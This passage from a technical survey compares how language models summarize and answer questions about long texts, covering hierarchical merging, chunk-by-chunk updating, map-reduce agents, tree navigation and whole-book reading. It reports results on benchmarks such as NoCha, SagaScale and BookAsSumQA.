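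In the readers' comments, an omission is something important that the summary leaves out. Depending on the model, between 33 and 65 percent of summaries lacked key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out crucial characters in 23 percent of theirs. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, a fault that Chang and colleagues had also seen in Claude 2. The percentage of faithful claims doesn't measure omissions or misplaced emphasis, because it covers only what the summary includes. The sentence about the detective exposing the nephew would also count as faithful.

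### Can a model do the checking?

The readers cost $40 per summary, so Kim and colleagues tried to replace them with models that judged one claim at a time. They scored each model's detection of unfaithful claims by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims that the model flagged with the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 when given the five passages that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and only 0.26 when given the quotations that the human readers had chosen. Given the entire book, it scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58.

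The human quotations were often short and hard to understand out of context, which may explain part of their poor result. But some readers also found that no quotation was enough to check certain claims. One wrote that the only accurate citation for claims about style and intent would be the whole book. Checking a summary can therefore be a whole-text task too, and a checker that looks up passages will have some of the same difficulties as the summarizer.

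Newer models are better at detecting errors in summaries, though still unreliable. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell if summaries of Chinese novels and English chapters are sound. Half the summaries contain errors, some planted, and guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50. On texts of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached 0.83, GPT-5.2 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. These figures are based on 100 summaries, so the smaller differences mean little.

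*LongNovel* also split up the checking, matching each short segment of a summary with passages from the novel and accepting the summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 did about as well as before, at 0.75, but the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.67 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Requiring every segment to pass explains why a weaker model's score falls more. If a checker wrongly rejects each sound segment with an independent probability of 5 percent, a sound summary with 20 segments passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

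### Returning the source text to the merge

A merging call normally has no way to check the summaries it receives. Ou and Lapata made the summary of one novel more accurate by adding passages from the source, and they tested several ways of supplying them. In one, a trained extractor picks out important sentences. In another, a keyword search uses each chunk's summary as its query. In the last, the model cites passages as it writes, and the system keeps the ones it cites most. The merging call then receives the passages, either alone or with the summaries.

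They ran these variants on 151 sets of US court documents and on 194 books from after 2022, with chunks of 8,000 tokens. One of their measures, PRISMA, breaks the generated summary and an expert's summary into single facts. It combines the share of generated facts that the expert's summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the generated summary contains. Another, AlignScore, measures agreement with the source text. For the books, the larger of their two models, Llama 3.1 70B, had these scores:

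| What the merging call receives | PRISMA | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| summaries only | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| summaries and extracted sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| summaries and retrieved passages | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| retrieved passages only | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| cited passages only | 21.8 | 78.4 |

The summaries in the last row have by far the best agreement with the source but the worst agreement with the experts about what happened in the book. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A quoted passage uses many words on one event, whereas a summary of the same length can cover several. Giving the smaller 8B model 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages at each merge instead of 8,000 raised its PRISMA score on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 38.4 it scored with summaries and passages together. The merging call apparently needs the summaries to select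 what matters and the source text to report it accurately.

For the one novel that Ou and Lapata checked by hand, only 49 percent of claims were correct when extracted sentences were used alone, ten points fewer than with plain merging. So AlignScore was a poor guide even to accuracy, at least for this book. One novel can't show how much adding source text to the summaries helps in general, and the PRISMA gains were modest, at 3.4 points on the books and at most 1.6 on the court documents.

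The method also does little to recover details that the first summaries leave out. The extractor learned from model-written summaries which sentences to pick, and the keyword search looks for passages that resemble the summary, so neither is likely to select the sentence in which the housekeeper stops the clock. At each higher level, the system chooses only from the passages that survived the level below, so it can't retrieve that sentence when the detective mentions the clock. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which merges findings from many documents, adopts the variant that replaces summaries with source text. This replacement may do less harm when there is a set question, since the question helps determine which passages matter.

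### Asking what the summary can answer

A more direct way to test what a summary preserves is to see which questions a model can answer from it. *BookAsSumQA* generates such questions automatically. GPT-4o-mini reads the book in pieces of 1,200 characters and builds a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are the book's characters, events and ideas and whose links describe how they are related. Each link has an importance score that grows when the relation comes up again. The most important links become questions with known answers.

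In this test, a model writes a summary of up to 300 tokens about one side of a book for each of 14 genres, such as romance or mystery. A model then uses each summary to answer the five questions closest to its genre. With GPT-4o-mini as the summarizer, merging scored 22.5 on ROUGE-1, another word-overlap measure, and updating scored 21.9. Plain retrieval, which looks up relevant passages and summarizes those, scored 21.4. The gap between merging and updating is small, but updating had no advantage in content here. The proofreaders in the BooookScore study had found its summaries more detailed, and the strict length limit may have removed that advantage.

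Book length affected scores more than the method did. For books under 20,000 words, merging scored 25.7 and retrieval 22.1. For books over 200,000 words, the scores were nearly equal, at 20.5 and 20.6. A longer book means more levels of merging and more material to fit into the same 300 tokens, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

It also has little to do with holistic understanding. Each question comes from a link between two entities, and the model finds those links by reading a couple of hundred words at a time. The model might link the housekeeper to the clock and the nephew to his alibi, but nothing in the procedure would connect those two links.

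Another problem is that the 30 books are out of copyright and well known, so the answering model may use knowledge from outside the summary, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics, five times from the full text and five times from memory. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. The judges preferred the summaries from the full text for most books, but for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some combinations of writer and judge favored the summaries from memory in nearly every pair. The same caution applies to *NexusSum* (2025), a system in which several agents summarize a narrative in stages. It reports a 30 percent gain on BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference summary, using the same collection of famous books.

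### Tracing what goes missing

Another way to measure content is to check which parts of the book the summary covers. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had a model match every sentence in summaries of 150 novels to the chapters it describes. The human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia skipped 22 percent of chapters. Averaged across prompts with and without the novel's text, GPT-5.4 skipped 17 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 percent and a small Qwen model 45 percent. None of these summaries came from merging, but the same count would work on merged ones. It would have revealed that the first generation was missing in *A History of Burning*. It would not show whether a summary connects two chapters, since the summary can describe each in a separate sentence without relating them.

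*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) includes a check for omissions. A model extracts short claims from every chunk of the documents, and other calls group the claims into themes and write these up. The system then looks for "orphans", claims that no longer appear in the result, and puts them back. A second pass over each full document looks for arguments that emerge only across several of its parts. On 152 documents about industrial policy, the system extracted over 17,500 claims. Morrissey lists persistent orphans among the system's failures and presents the run as a demonstration, without comparing it to other methods. The check also misses any detail that no call recorded as a claim.

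*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a single fact through successive versions of an assistant's running summary of its conversations with a user. After session 8, the user's favorite skincare brand appears 40 percent of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary has grown to 1,255 words, and the brand appears 93 percent of the way through. The next five rewrites all exceed the word limit, so the program cuts off the end, and the brand disappears. At session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerns the user's niece. The brand was lost because of its position in the summary, not because it was deemed unimportant.

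Better training could reduce such losses. In OpenAI's experiment, the reward for a summary depended only on the text that the call had received. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, instead reward each update of a running summary for how useful it will be later. During training, a second model, the critic, has access to the questions that will come at the end and to their answers. If z is the current summary, Y the correct answers and q the critic's probability, the main reward is

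log [ q(Y | z) / q(Y) ]

This reward is positive when the summary makes the correct answers more likely than they would be without it. Dividing by q(Y) keeps a useless summary from earning a reward just because the questions are easy. A summarizer trained on this reward alone might learn to write plausible answers that weren't in anything it read, so Jeong and colleagues add a second reward for staying close to the previous summary and the new text.

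This could lead a call to keep the stopped clock before anyone has died. On scientific papers and simulated conversations, the method beat prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning without the extra rewards. A version for novels would need training questions about connections between distant chapters, because keeping the clock earns a reward only if a question depends on it.

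## Answering questions by map-reduce and by navigating a document, 2023 to 2025

A language model call can pick out relevant text more easily when it is given a question than when it is only asked to summarize. This advantage had already helped in OpenAI's small trial, and several systems from 2023 onward rely on it. These systems differ mainly in what their calls pass to each other. Even with the question, a call can miss a passage that is necessary for the answer but doesn't look relevant.

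### A question in two steps

One question in HotpotQA, a test set based on Wikipedia, is what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The question does not name her, but the article on the film identifies her as Shirley Temple. The article on Temple gives the answer, chief of protocol of the United States.

Suppose the two articles are in different chunks and a system uses plain map-reduce. The call on the first chunk reports that Temple played Corliss Archer and that the text mentions no government position. The second chunk describes a child star who became a diplomat. If it doesn't mention Corliss Archer or the film, nothing in it links her to the question, so the call on that chunk reports nothing relevant. The final call then receives the name without the position. A large model might still answer correctly from facts about Temple learned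 in training, but that wouldn't work for an obscure actress.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured this effect with a small model that scores whether a paragraph supports an answer. The test was how often the model scored a needed paragraph higher than an irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.927 on questions that a single paragraph can answer, but only 0.643 on HotpotQA and 0.560 on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps. Ordinary search has a similar weakness because it ranks passages by their similarity to the question. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) notes that the passage with the answer often shares few words with the question.

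Asking about the second step separately solves much of the problem. When Kumar used the subquestions supplied with MuSiQue, the score for paragraphs needed in later steps rose from 0.546 to 0.840. Without supplied subquestions, a system has to write its own, and it can't ask about Temple until it has learned that she played the part. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the subquestions, the score was 0.637 if it had read the top search result first and 0.533 if it had not. The chunk readers in the systems below are much larger than Kumar's scorer, so they may guess better, but they also lack the answer to the earlier step.

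### Structured answers from every chunk

*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the parallel calls of map-reduce but changed what each one returns. Each call on a chunk returns four fields: the relevant facts, the reasoning from them, an answer, and a confidence score out of 5. If the results are too long for one call, further calls condense them in the same format. A last call then writes the final answer.

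The facts and reasoning are meant to help when evidence in one chunk depends on evidence in another, and the confidence scores are meant to help when chunks give contradictory answers. Every call includes the same examples to make the scores comparable. For a text in which Jerry can swim and wants to be an athlete, the examples give 5 points to the claim that he can swim, 3.5 to the claim that he will become an athlete, and 0 to the claim that he can play chess.

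Zhou and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, whose inputs average over 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, with a window of only 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.7, while GPT-4 averaged 57.3 in a single pass. Only Qwen2-72B worked both ways, which makes it the better comparison. It averaged 54.7 in a single pass and 66.0 with the chunked method. On two of the tasks it scored 100 both ways; these are the other seven:

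| Task | Qwen2-72B, single pass | Qwen2-72B, chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 29.0 | 98.8 |
| Identify a speaker in a script | 23.0 | 46.5 |
| Find a bug in code | 45.4 | 54.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions on novels | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Open questions on novels | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Summarize a novel | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Find a particular number in a list | 59.7 | 54.3 |

More than two thirds of the average gain comes from looking up keys, a task that splits perfectly because one chunk contains the entire answer. The gains on novels are about 2 points or less. The single-pass scores on novels are probably too low, since many of the novels exceed Qwen2's 128,000-token limit.

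When Zhou and colleagues removed the shared confidence examples, Llama 3's average on the four English-language tasks fell from 41.2 to 39.2. When they also removed the structured format with its four fields, the average fell to 25.9. A bare answer from each chunk evidently leaves out much of the information the final call depends on.

For the question about Temple, the format helps if the second call lists her government posts among the relevant facts. If the call instead outputs "NO INFORMATION", the system ignores the chunk and the posts are lost, as in plain map-reduce. Formal accounts from 2025 and 2026 treat this kind of loss separately from a call's own reading errors.

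Contradictory answers are easier to deal with, because the system can detect that something is wrong. In *LongAgent* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024), readers that disagreed shared their chunks. In one example, the question was where a writer named Sander had published an article on racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-two readers answered the Wall Street Journal and one answered the Yale Law Journal. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer, but the system combined the chunks of one reader from each side, asked again and got the correct answer, the Yale Law Journal.

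This works because a reader whose chunk contains the answer usually finds it, while readers without it often make one up. The exchange raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 points on texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In effect, it lets a reader see the two disputed chunks together. It wouldn't help in the Temple example, because the reader of her biography reports nothing that could conflict with another reader's answer.

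### A message passed from chunk to chunk

In the system that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chain of Agents*, each call knows what earlier calls found. The calls, or workers, read the chunks in order. Worker i receives its instructions I, the previous worker's message, its own chunk cᵢ and the question q, and writes a new message:

messageᵢ = LLM(I, messageᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, q)

A separate manager call receives the last message and the question, and writes the answer. This is incremental updating with a question added.

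In one published example, the question is about the main destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker notes in its message that he contributed to Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses. The third worker reads that Ulysses explored the Sun's polar regions and adds this because the message already mentions Ulysses. The manager correctly answers "Sun", while a system that searches for similar passages answers "Mars".

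The chain can answer the question about Temple in the same way if the film comes before the biography. If the biography comes first, the worker that reads it has no indication that Temple matters and may leave her government career out of its message. The worker that reads about the film then has her name but not the career information needed to answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared several arrangements using Google's text-bison model with an 8,000-token window. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The NarrativeQA questions come from the set OpenAI had also used.

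| Arrangement | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, text cut off at the window limit | 45.6 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| Parallel readers, majority vote | 43.0 | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| Parallel readers, manager | 50.6 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| Chain without a manager | 48.6 | 26.8 | 20.8 |
| Chain with a manager | 53.6 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Same chain, chunks in reverse order | 51.8 | 29.8 | 21.6 |
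| Same chain, chunks in random order | 56.1 | 34.6 | 23.6 |

The parallel readers with a manager are essentially plain map-reduce. Passing messages between workers scored 3 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 8 higher on MuSiQue, which fits the idea that messages help more when a question takes more steps. The manager also helped a lot, though it receives less information than the last worker, which gets both the previous message and a chunk of the text. Its value must come from separating answering from reading. Giving the manager all the workers' messages made the results worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the messages.

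They also ran the chain on five random orders of the chunks and used the correct answers to pick the best result. This scored 75.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.1 for the best of five runs in the normal order. The method isn't a usable system, but the result suggests the chain can answer some questions in one order but not another.

These chains were short, averaging fewer than three workers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. When Zhou and colleagues ran the method with Llama 3 on InfiniteBench, its average score was only 16.0, and it found a planted passkey 9 percent of the time. With a window of 8,000 tokens, a passkey text takes more than a dozen workers, and every worker after the one that finds the passkey has to copy it into the next message. But Zhou and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have set up the chain well. In the original experiments, the chain beat the alternatives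 on NarrativeQA with about 12 workers per text.

The comparison with single-pass reading is also doubtful. On NarrativeQA texts that fit into Claude 3 Opus's 200,000-token window, the model scored 7.2 when it read the whole text and 24.4 when it worked as a chain. But text-bison scored 12.0 on the full set after reading only the start of each text. Claude may have given long answers, which lose points when the correct answer is a few words. Within a few months, GPT-4o scored over 40 on NarrativeQA in a single pass.

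### Walking down a tree of summaries

The systems described so far read every chunk for every question. MemWalker, introduced in *Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023), instead lets the model choose what to read. Before seeing any question, it builds a tree of summaries much like OpenAI's, so the same tree can serve many questions. When a question arrives, the model starts at the top, reads the summaries one level down, explains which is most likely to lead to the answer and moves there. At the bottom it reads the original chunk, then either answers or goes back up to try another branch.

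In one example, the question is why Ro, a young Martian, changed his mind about his people being backward. The model picks a branch that mentions his dealings with visitors from Earth and reads a chunk in which he is hunting rat-like creatures. The answer isn't there, so the model goes back up and opens the next chunk, in which Ro reconsiders.

Chen and colleagues ran MemWalker on Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter model with a window of 4,096 tokens. MemWalker answered 67.4 percent of 187 multiple-choice questions about stories from QuALITY correctly. The same model got 70.1 percent when it read as much of the end of each story as would fit in a single call, and 51.3 percent when it used a running summary. On stories of more than 8,000 tokens, MemWalker got 73.6 percent and the single call got 72.5, a difference of at most two questions. MemWalker's lead was larger on long government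 reports, where it got 60.4 percent and the single call got 56.3.

As the model moves through the tree, it keeps text from the nodes it has visited, which Chen and colleagues call working memory. Without this memory, accuracy fell by 5 to 13 percent across the three datasets. A few summaries apparently supplied the context that a chunk from the middle of a story lacks. The ability to turn back also mattered. The model turned back on 15 to 19 percent of questions and answered 60 to 79 percent of those correctly.

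In principle, this design can answer the question about Temple. The model could find her name in the chunk about the film, then go back up the tree and look for her biography. But the summaries would have to mention her, and Chen and colleagues didn't test questions built to require two distant passages. The stopped clock in the country-house mystery would be harder to find, because the model navigates only by the summaries and none of them mentions the clock.

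*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) criticizes MemWalker's tree because a model has to climb to the top and back down to get from the first chunk to the last. The paper's version of MemWalker, using Google's PaLM 2-L, scored 66.7 percent on QuALITY. Zhang and colleagues reported 83.4 percent for text-unicorn, another large PaLM 2 model, when it read each story in a single call. The stories average only about 5,000 words, so most fit in text-unicorn's window, and navigation had little benefit once a model could read the whole story.

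### Asking every chunk again

A lead agent can handle the second step more directly by sending a new question to the readers of all the chunks. In *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the lead never sees the document. It sends a question to a separate reader for each chunk, collects their findings and decides what to ask next. For the Temple question, it could first ask who played Corliss Archer, and then ask every reader which government positions Shirley Temple held. The order of the two articles no longer matters, and a reader that first judged the biography irrelevant can still find the answer there when it gets the second question. Recursive language models also allow a system to return to the text, because they keep it in a program variable.

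The PARSER paper tests newer models on HotpotQA questions, with the relevant articles buried in up to 896,000 tokens of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading everything in one pass, got 82.0 percent right at 7,000 tokens and 78.9 percent at 896,000. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 77.3 to 46.9 percent. With that smaller model as the lead, PARSER averaged 86.8 percent across all lengths, compared with 80.5 for DeepSeek. An answer counts as correct here if it contains the right phrase, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier word-overlap scores.

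The lead agent had also trained on HotpotQA questions, which makes its advantage over DeepSeek hard to interpret. The comparison with chain-like systems is fairer because the researchers trained those systems on the same data. With a 4-billion-parameter model, PARSER beat the best chain-like system by 5.7 points on average and by 12.0 points on the longest inputs. Changing the position of the evidence in the text considerably changed the chain-like systems' accuracy but hardly affected PARSER's.

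Returning to the text doesn't always help. *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026) describes a system that searches page images and learns to keep pages it is unsure about. Letting it reconsider the pages it had rejected lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 76.8 percent, because it brought back irrelevant pages and recovered almost no needed ones. The paper adds that longer chains of reasoning might make a second look more useful.

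### What an overview adds to a search

Another remedy is to give the search knowledge of the whole document from the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, call this knowledge a "mindscape" and supply it as a summary of the document, which GPT-4o writes by hierarchical merging.

A retriever normally turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers, called vectors, and picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. In the mindscape system, the retriever reads the question followed by the summary. It takes one vector at the end of the question and another after the summary, and combines them:

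search vector = δ × (vector after question) + (1 − δ) × (vector after summary)

With δ set to 0.5, both count equally. The model that answers the question can also receive the summary, along with the retrieved passages. This makes it possible to test the two uses separately. The scores below are averages over five sets of questions about long narratives, with Qwen2.5 models writing the answers:

| Where the summary goes | 72B model | 14B model |
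|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; ordinary retrieval | 59.5 | 51.9 |
| To the answering model | 64.7 | 57.8 |
| To the retriever | 66.4 | 59.5 |
| To both | 67.9 | 62.0 |
| To the answering model, with no passages | 55.6 | 49.1 |

The summary helped in both places, but it couldn't replace the passages. The table overstates how much the summary helped the retriever, because that retriever had also received special training. On NarrativeQA, the original retriever found 41.8 percent of the relevant passages among its top three results. Training without the summary raised this to 55.6 percent, and training with the summary raised it to 62.7 percent, so the summary accounts for about a third of the improvement. Giving the summary to the original retriever without training lowered the figure to 26.2 percent, apparently because the summary overwhelmed the question.

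The full system's score on NarrativeQA fell only from 53.6 to 51.5 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries instead of GPT-4o, so the overview didn't have to be especially good. A summary that guides a search can leave out many details, since the system can still find them in the original text. The small drop also makes it less likely that the gains came mainly from what GPT-4o remembered about famous books.

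That could help with the country-house mystery. Even if the summary omits the stopped clock, it might mention that a clock exposed the nephew. A question about how the detective knew could then lead the retriever to passages about clocks, including the one with the housekeeper. An overview would probably help less with the HotpotQA question, because a short summary of hundreds of unrelated articles is unlikely to mention Temple's role in the film.

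On another selection of NarrativeQA questions, the complete system scored 49.5 after reading about 13,000 tokens per question, while GPT-4o scored 46.5 after reading up to 128,000 tokens of the text in a single pass. But the system's answering model had trained on NarrativeQA. When GPT-4o answered from passages the mindscape retriever chose, without seeing the summary, it scored 38.9. The 46.5 comes from a separate study, so the setups may differ, but reading only selected passages seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score, even though an overview had guided the selection.

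## Reading the whole book in one pass, 2024 to 2026

By the middle of 2024, several models could read 128,000 tokens or more in one call, enough for an average novel. The stopped clock and the nephew's alibi could now both be in the input of a single call, without a summary that might omit one of them. It was still unclear whether a model would connect two facts hundreds of pages apart. The usual test of long inputs, called "needle in a haystack", hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question about it. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score at 128,000 tokens, but the test measures only retrieval.

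### Claims written by readers

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built a harder test called NoCha with the help of 23 people who had recently read new fiction. These readers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character in a book. The test has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The books average 127,000 tokens. A model receives a whole book and one claim, and has to decide whether the claim is true.

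NoCha's website gives an example pair of claims about a fantasy novel. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The key turns out to be the cure for a poison, so there is no portal for her to identify.

A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Answering "true" every time would get half the claims right but no pairs, and random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. The table gives the scores of the six commercial models. Some models' context windows were too short for the longest books, and Google's models refused to process some other books, so the last column covers only the pairs that all six attempted.

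| Model | Correct pairs, all attempted | Correct pairs, 354 shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The five models with downloadable weights all scored below 25 percent, partly because some of them favored one answer. In one setup, for example, Gemma-10M labeled 77.5 percent of the true claims correctly but only 18.7 percent of the false ones.

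Other readers of six of the books labeled 152 claims and agreed with the claims' writers on 97.4 percent of them. GPT-4o was right on about 77 percent of single claims, far below the readers. Its 55.8 percent score is for pairs of claims, so it isn't comparable to the readers' figure.

A correct label didn't always mean that the model had understood the book. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. GPT-4o gave a faulty explanation for 21.7 percent of the claims it had labeled correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 65.9 percent.

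### How much of the book a claim needs

Readers also sorted 121 of the pairs by how much text one needs to judge them. Nearly half required reasoning over the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues compared the six models' results on these pairs with those of GPT-4o when it received only excerpts, chosen by a keyword search:

| Text needed | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
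|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

The models did worst on claims about the whole book, but they also missed two in five of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, even though those sentences were in their input. In NoCha, these sentences are part of the story, so they are harder to find than a planted needle, which usually has nothing to do with the text around it.

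The table's whole-book column averages six models, most of them weaker than GPT-4o, which makes 50 excerpts look as good as the whole book. In a fairer comparison on the shared pairs, GPT-4o got 58.2 percent right with the whole book and 51.0 percent with 50 excerpts, which made up about a sixth of a book on average. The excerpts were in order of relevance instead of story order, and Karpinska and colleagues think this hurt most on whole-book claims. The result favors reading the full text, but some of the 7-point lead may come from having the events in the right order.

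*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best NoCha score rose to 67.4 percent with OpenAI's o1-preview. That model was trained to reason at length before answering, so the improvement may come as much from reasoning as from better use of the book. Because the model dates from 2024, its score is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Keeping the model the same

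Many comparisons between reading methods also change the model. *CourtPressGER* (2025) tests how well models turn German court rulings into press releases. Models with large windows, such as GPT-4o, read the whole ruling, while smaller models work from merged summaries. If GPT-4o writes the better press release, this could be because it read the whole ruling or because it is a better model. The FABLES study raises the same doubt, since Claude 3 Opus had the largest chunks and wrote the most faithful summaries. Training can also skew a comparison in favor of splitting. PARSER beat single-pass reading by a larger model, but its lead agent was specially trained, which may have contributed to the result.

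*Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest comparison of merging, updating and working from the full text in one go. GPT-4 Turbo used each method to write a profile of the main character in each of 47 recent novels, all under 120,000 tokens. A second model rated each part of each profile from 1 to 5 for agreement with a profile based on literary experts' analyses. GPT-4 Turbo also answered multiple-choice questions about why the character had made certain decisions, using only the profile.

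| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average | Correct answers on motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One go | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 | 56.8% |
| Merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 51.9% |
| Updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 61.1% |

Reading in one go gave the best profile in every category. A better model, more training or a larger token budget can't explain this, since with merging and updating the model also read the whole book, plus its own summaries. However, the chunks had only 3,000 tokens, so a novel could be split into as many as 40. Larger chunks might have narrowed the gap, as they did for Claude 2's updated summaries in the BooookScore study.

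The order was different on the questions about motives, where updating came first. The percentages imply about 160 questions, so updating beat one go by roughly seven, which could easily be chance. Still, a profile that agrees better with the experts is not necessarily more useful for explaining a decision. When Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the updated profiles in a test on all 126 of their novels, removing the events lowered accuracy the most, from 57.8 to 48.5 percent. This may explain why merging, which had the weakest account of events, did worst on motives, but it doesn't explain why updating beat one go, which had the best account of events.

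The structure of some novels confused the models. *Trust* contains another novel, whose hero, Benjamin Rask, is based on Andrew Bevel, a character in the outer story. A model gave Bevel's traits to Rask. Keeping the two characters apart requires understanding how the stories are related, and a model may not understand this even with both stories in its input.

### Whole novels and searches

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers longer books and stronger models. It has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, some close to a million tokens long. A model generated the questions using plot summaries from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, which the tested models didn't get. The researchers then removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. About a tenth of the questions remained, and no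 model answered more than 11.7 percent of these from memory.

Each model answered the questions in three ways. It received either the three passages that a search ranked as most similar to the question, or the results of up to eight searches that it directed itself, or the whole novel. Five configurations could take a million tokens:

| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
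| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

The four stronger configurations scored 14 to 19 points higher when they read the whole novel than when they searched it repeatedly. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from reading the whole novel, even though the novels also fit in its context window. Reading the full text therefore helps only if the model can use it, and a weak model may do as well with a few good passages.

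Across all the models, reading the whole text scored only 4.4 points higher than repeated searching on books that fit into each model's context window. The gap may be small partly because some models stopped following simple instructions when the input was long. Du and colleagues found that o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to put the final answer in the required format after reading a whole novel.

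Eight searches that each return three 512-token passages supply at most about 12,000 tokens, while the English novels average over 250,000. The experiment therefore shows that strong models do better with the whole book than with a small selection from it. Du and colleagues didn't test a system that reads every chunk and combines the results, so the experiment doesn't show how strong models would do with one.

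### Cases where splitting worked better

Pham and colleagues needed thousands of true and false claims to train models for tests like NoCha. They first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet whole books, averaging 90,000 tokens, and asked it to write claims with explanations. Of 52 claims checked by hand, only 26.9 percent were free of errors. They then had Claude outline each book chapter by chapter and write claims from the outlines, sometimes with a short summary of the whole book for context. Of 66 claims written this way, 83.3 percent were free of errors, and each claim cost 5 cents instead of 7.

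Most of the improvement was in citing the right chapters and avoiding duplicates. When Claude worked from the whole book, 28.9 percent of claims had an explanation that cited the wrong chapters, compared with 4.6 percent when it worked from outlines that kept the chapters separate. Duplicates fell from 17.3 to 3.0 percent, although Claude was supposed to remove them in both procedures. The share of claims that were wrong about the book, or whose false version was true, hardly changed, at 11.5 percent with the whole book and 9.1 percent with the outlines, or six claims in each case.

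The outlines also limited what the claims could be about. A small Llama model trained on the new claims reached 76.0 percent on claims of the same kind, but only 32.2 percent on NoCha. Pham and colleagues think NoCha was harder mainly because its human readers wrote about details that the outlines leave out. Compressed overviews usually lose such details, and these outlines did too, even though they kept about a tenth of each book, far more than an ordinary summary does.

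*AstroMLab 5* (2025) describes a project that summarized 408,590 astrophysics papers. When models read a whole paper at once, they often left out important details, especially about methods. The researchers instead compressed each paper in chunks of about 10,000 characters, giving the model the earlier compressed chunks as context. This took several times as many tokens as a single pass, so the improvement could come from the extra computation as well as from the splitting. The project began in late 2023, and the paper reports no scores for the two methods. The omissions are still instructive because scientific papers are much shorter than novels.

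### Main points and details

A model that reads a whole book may recall its broad developments but miss specific details. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured this with their HAMLET method. They cut 16 new novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the facts in each chunk as a tree. The root is the chunk's main theme, the branches are its supporting ideas or plot developments, and the leaves are specific details. The stopped clock in the country-house mystery would be a leaf.

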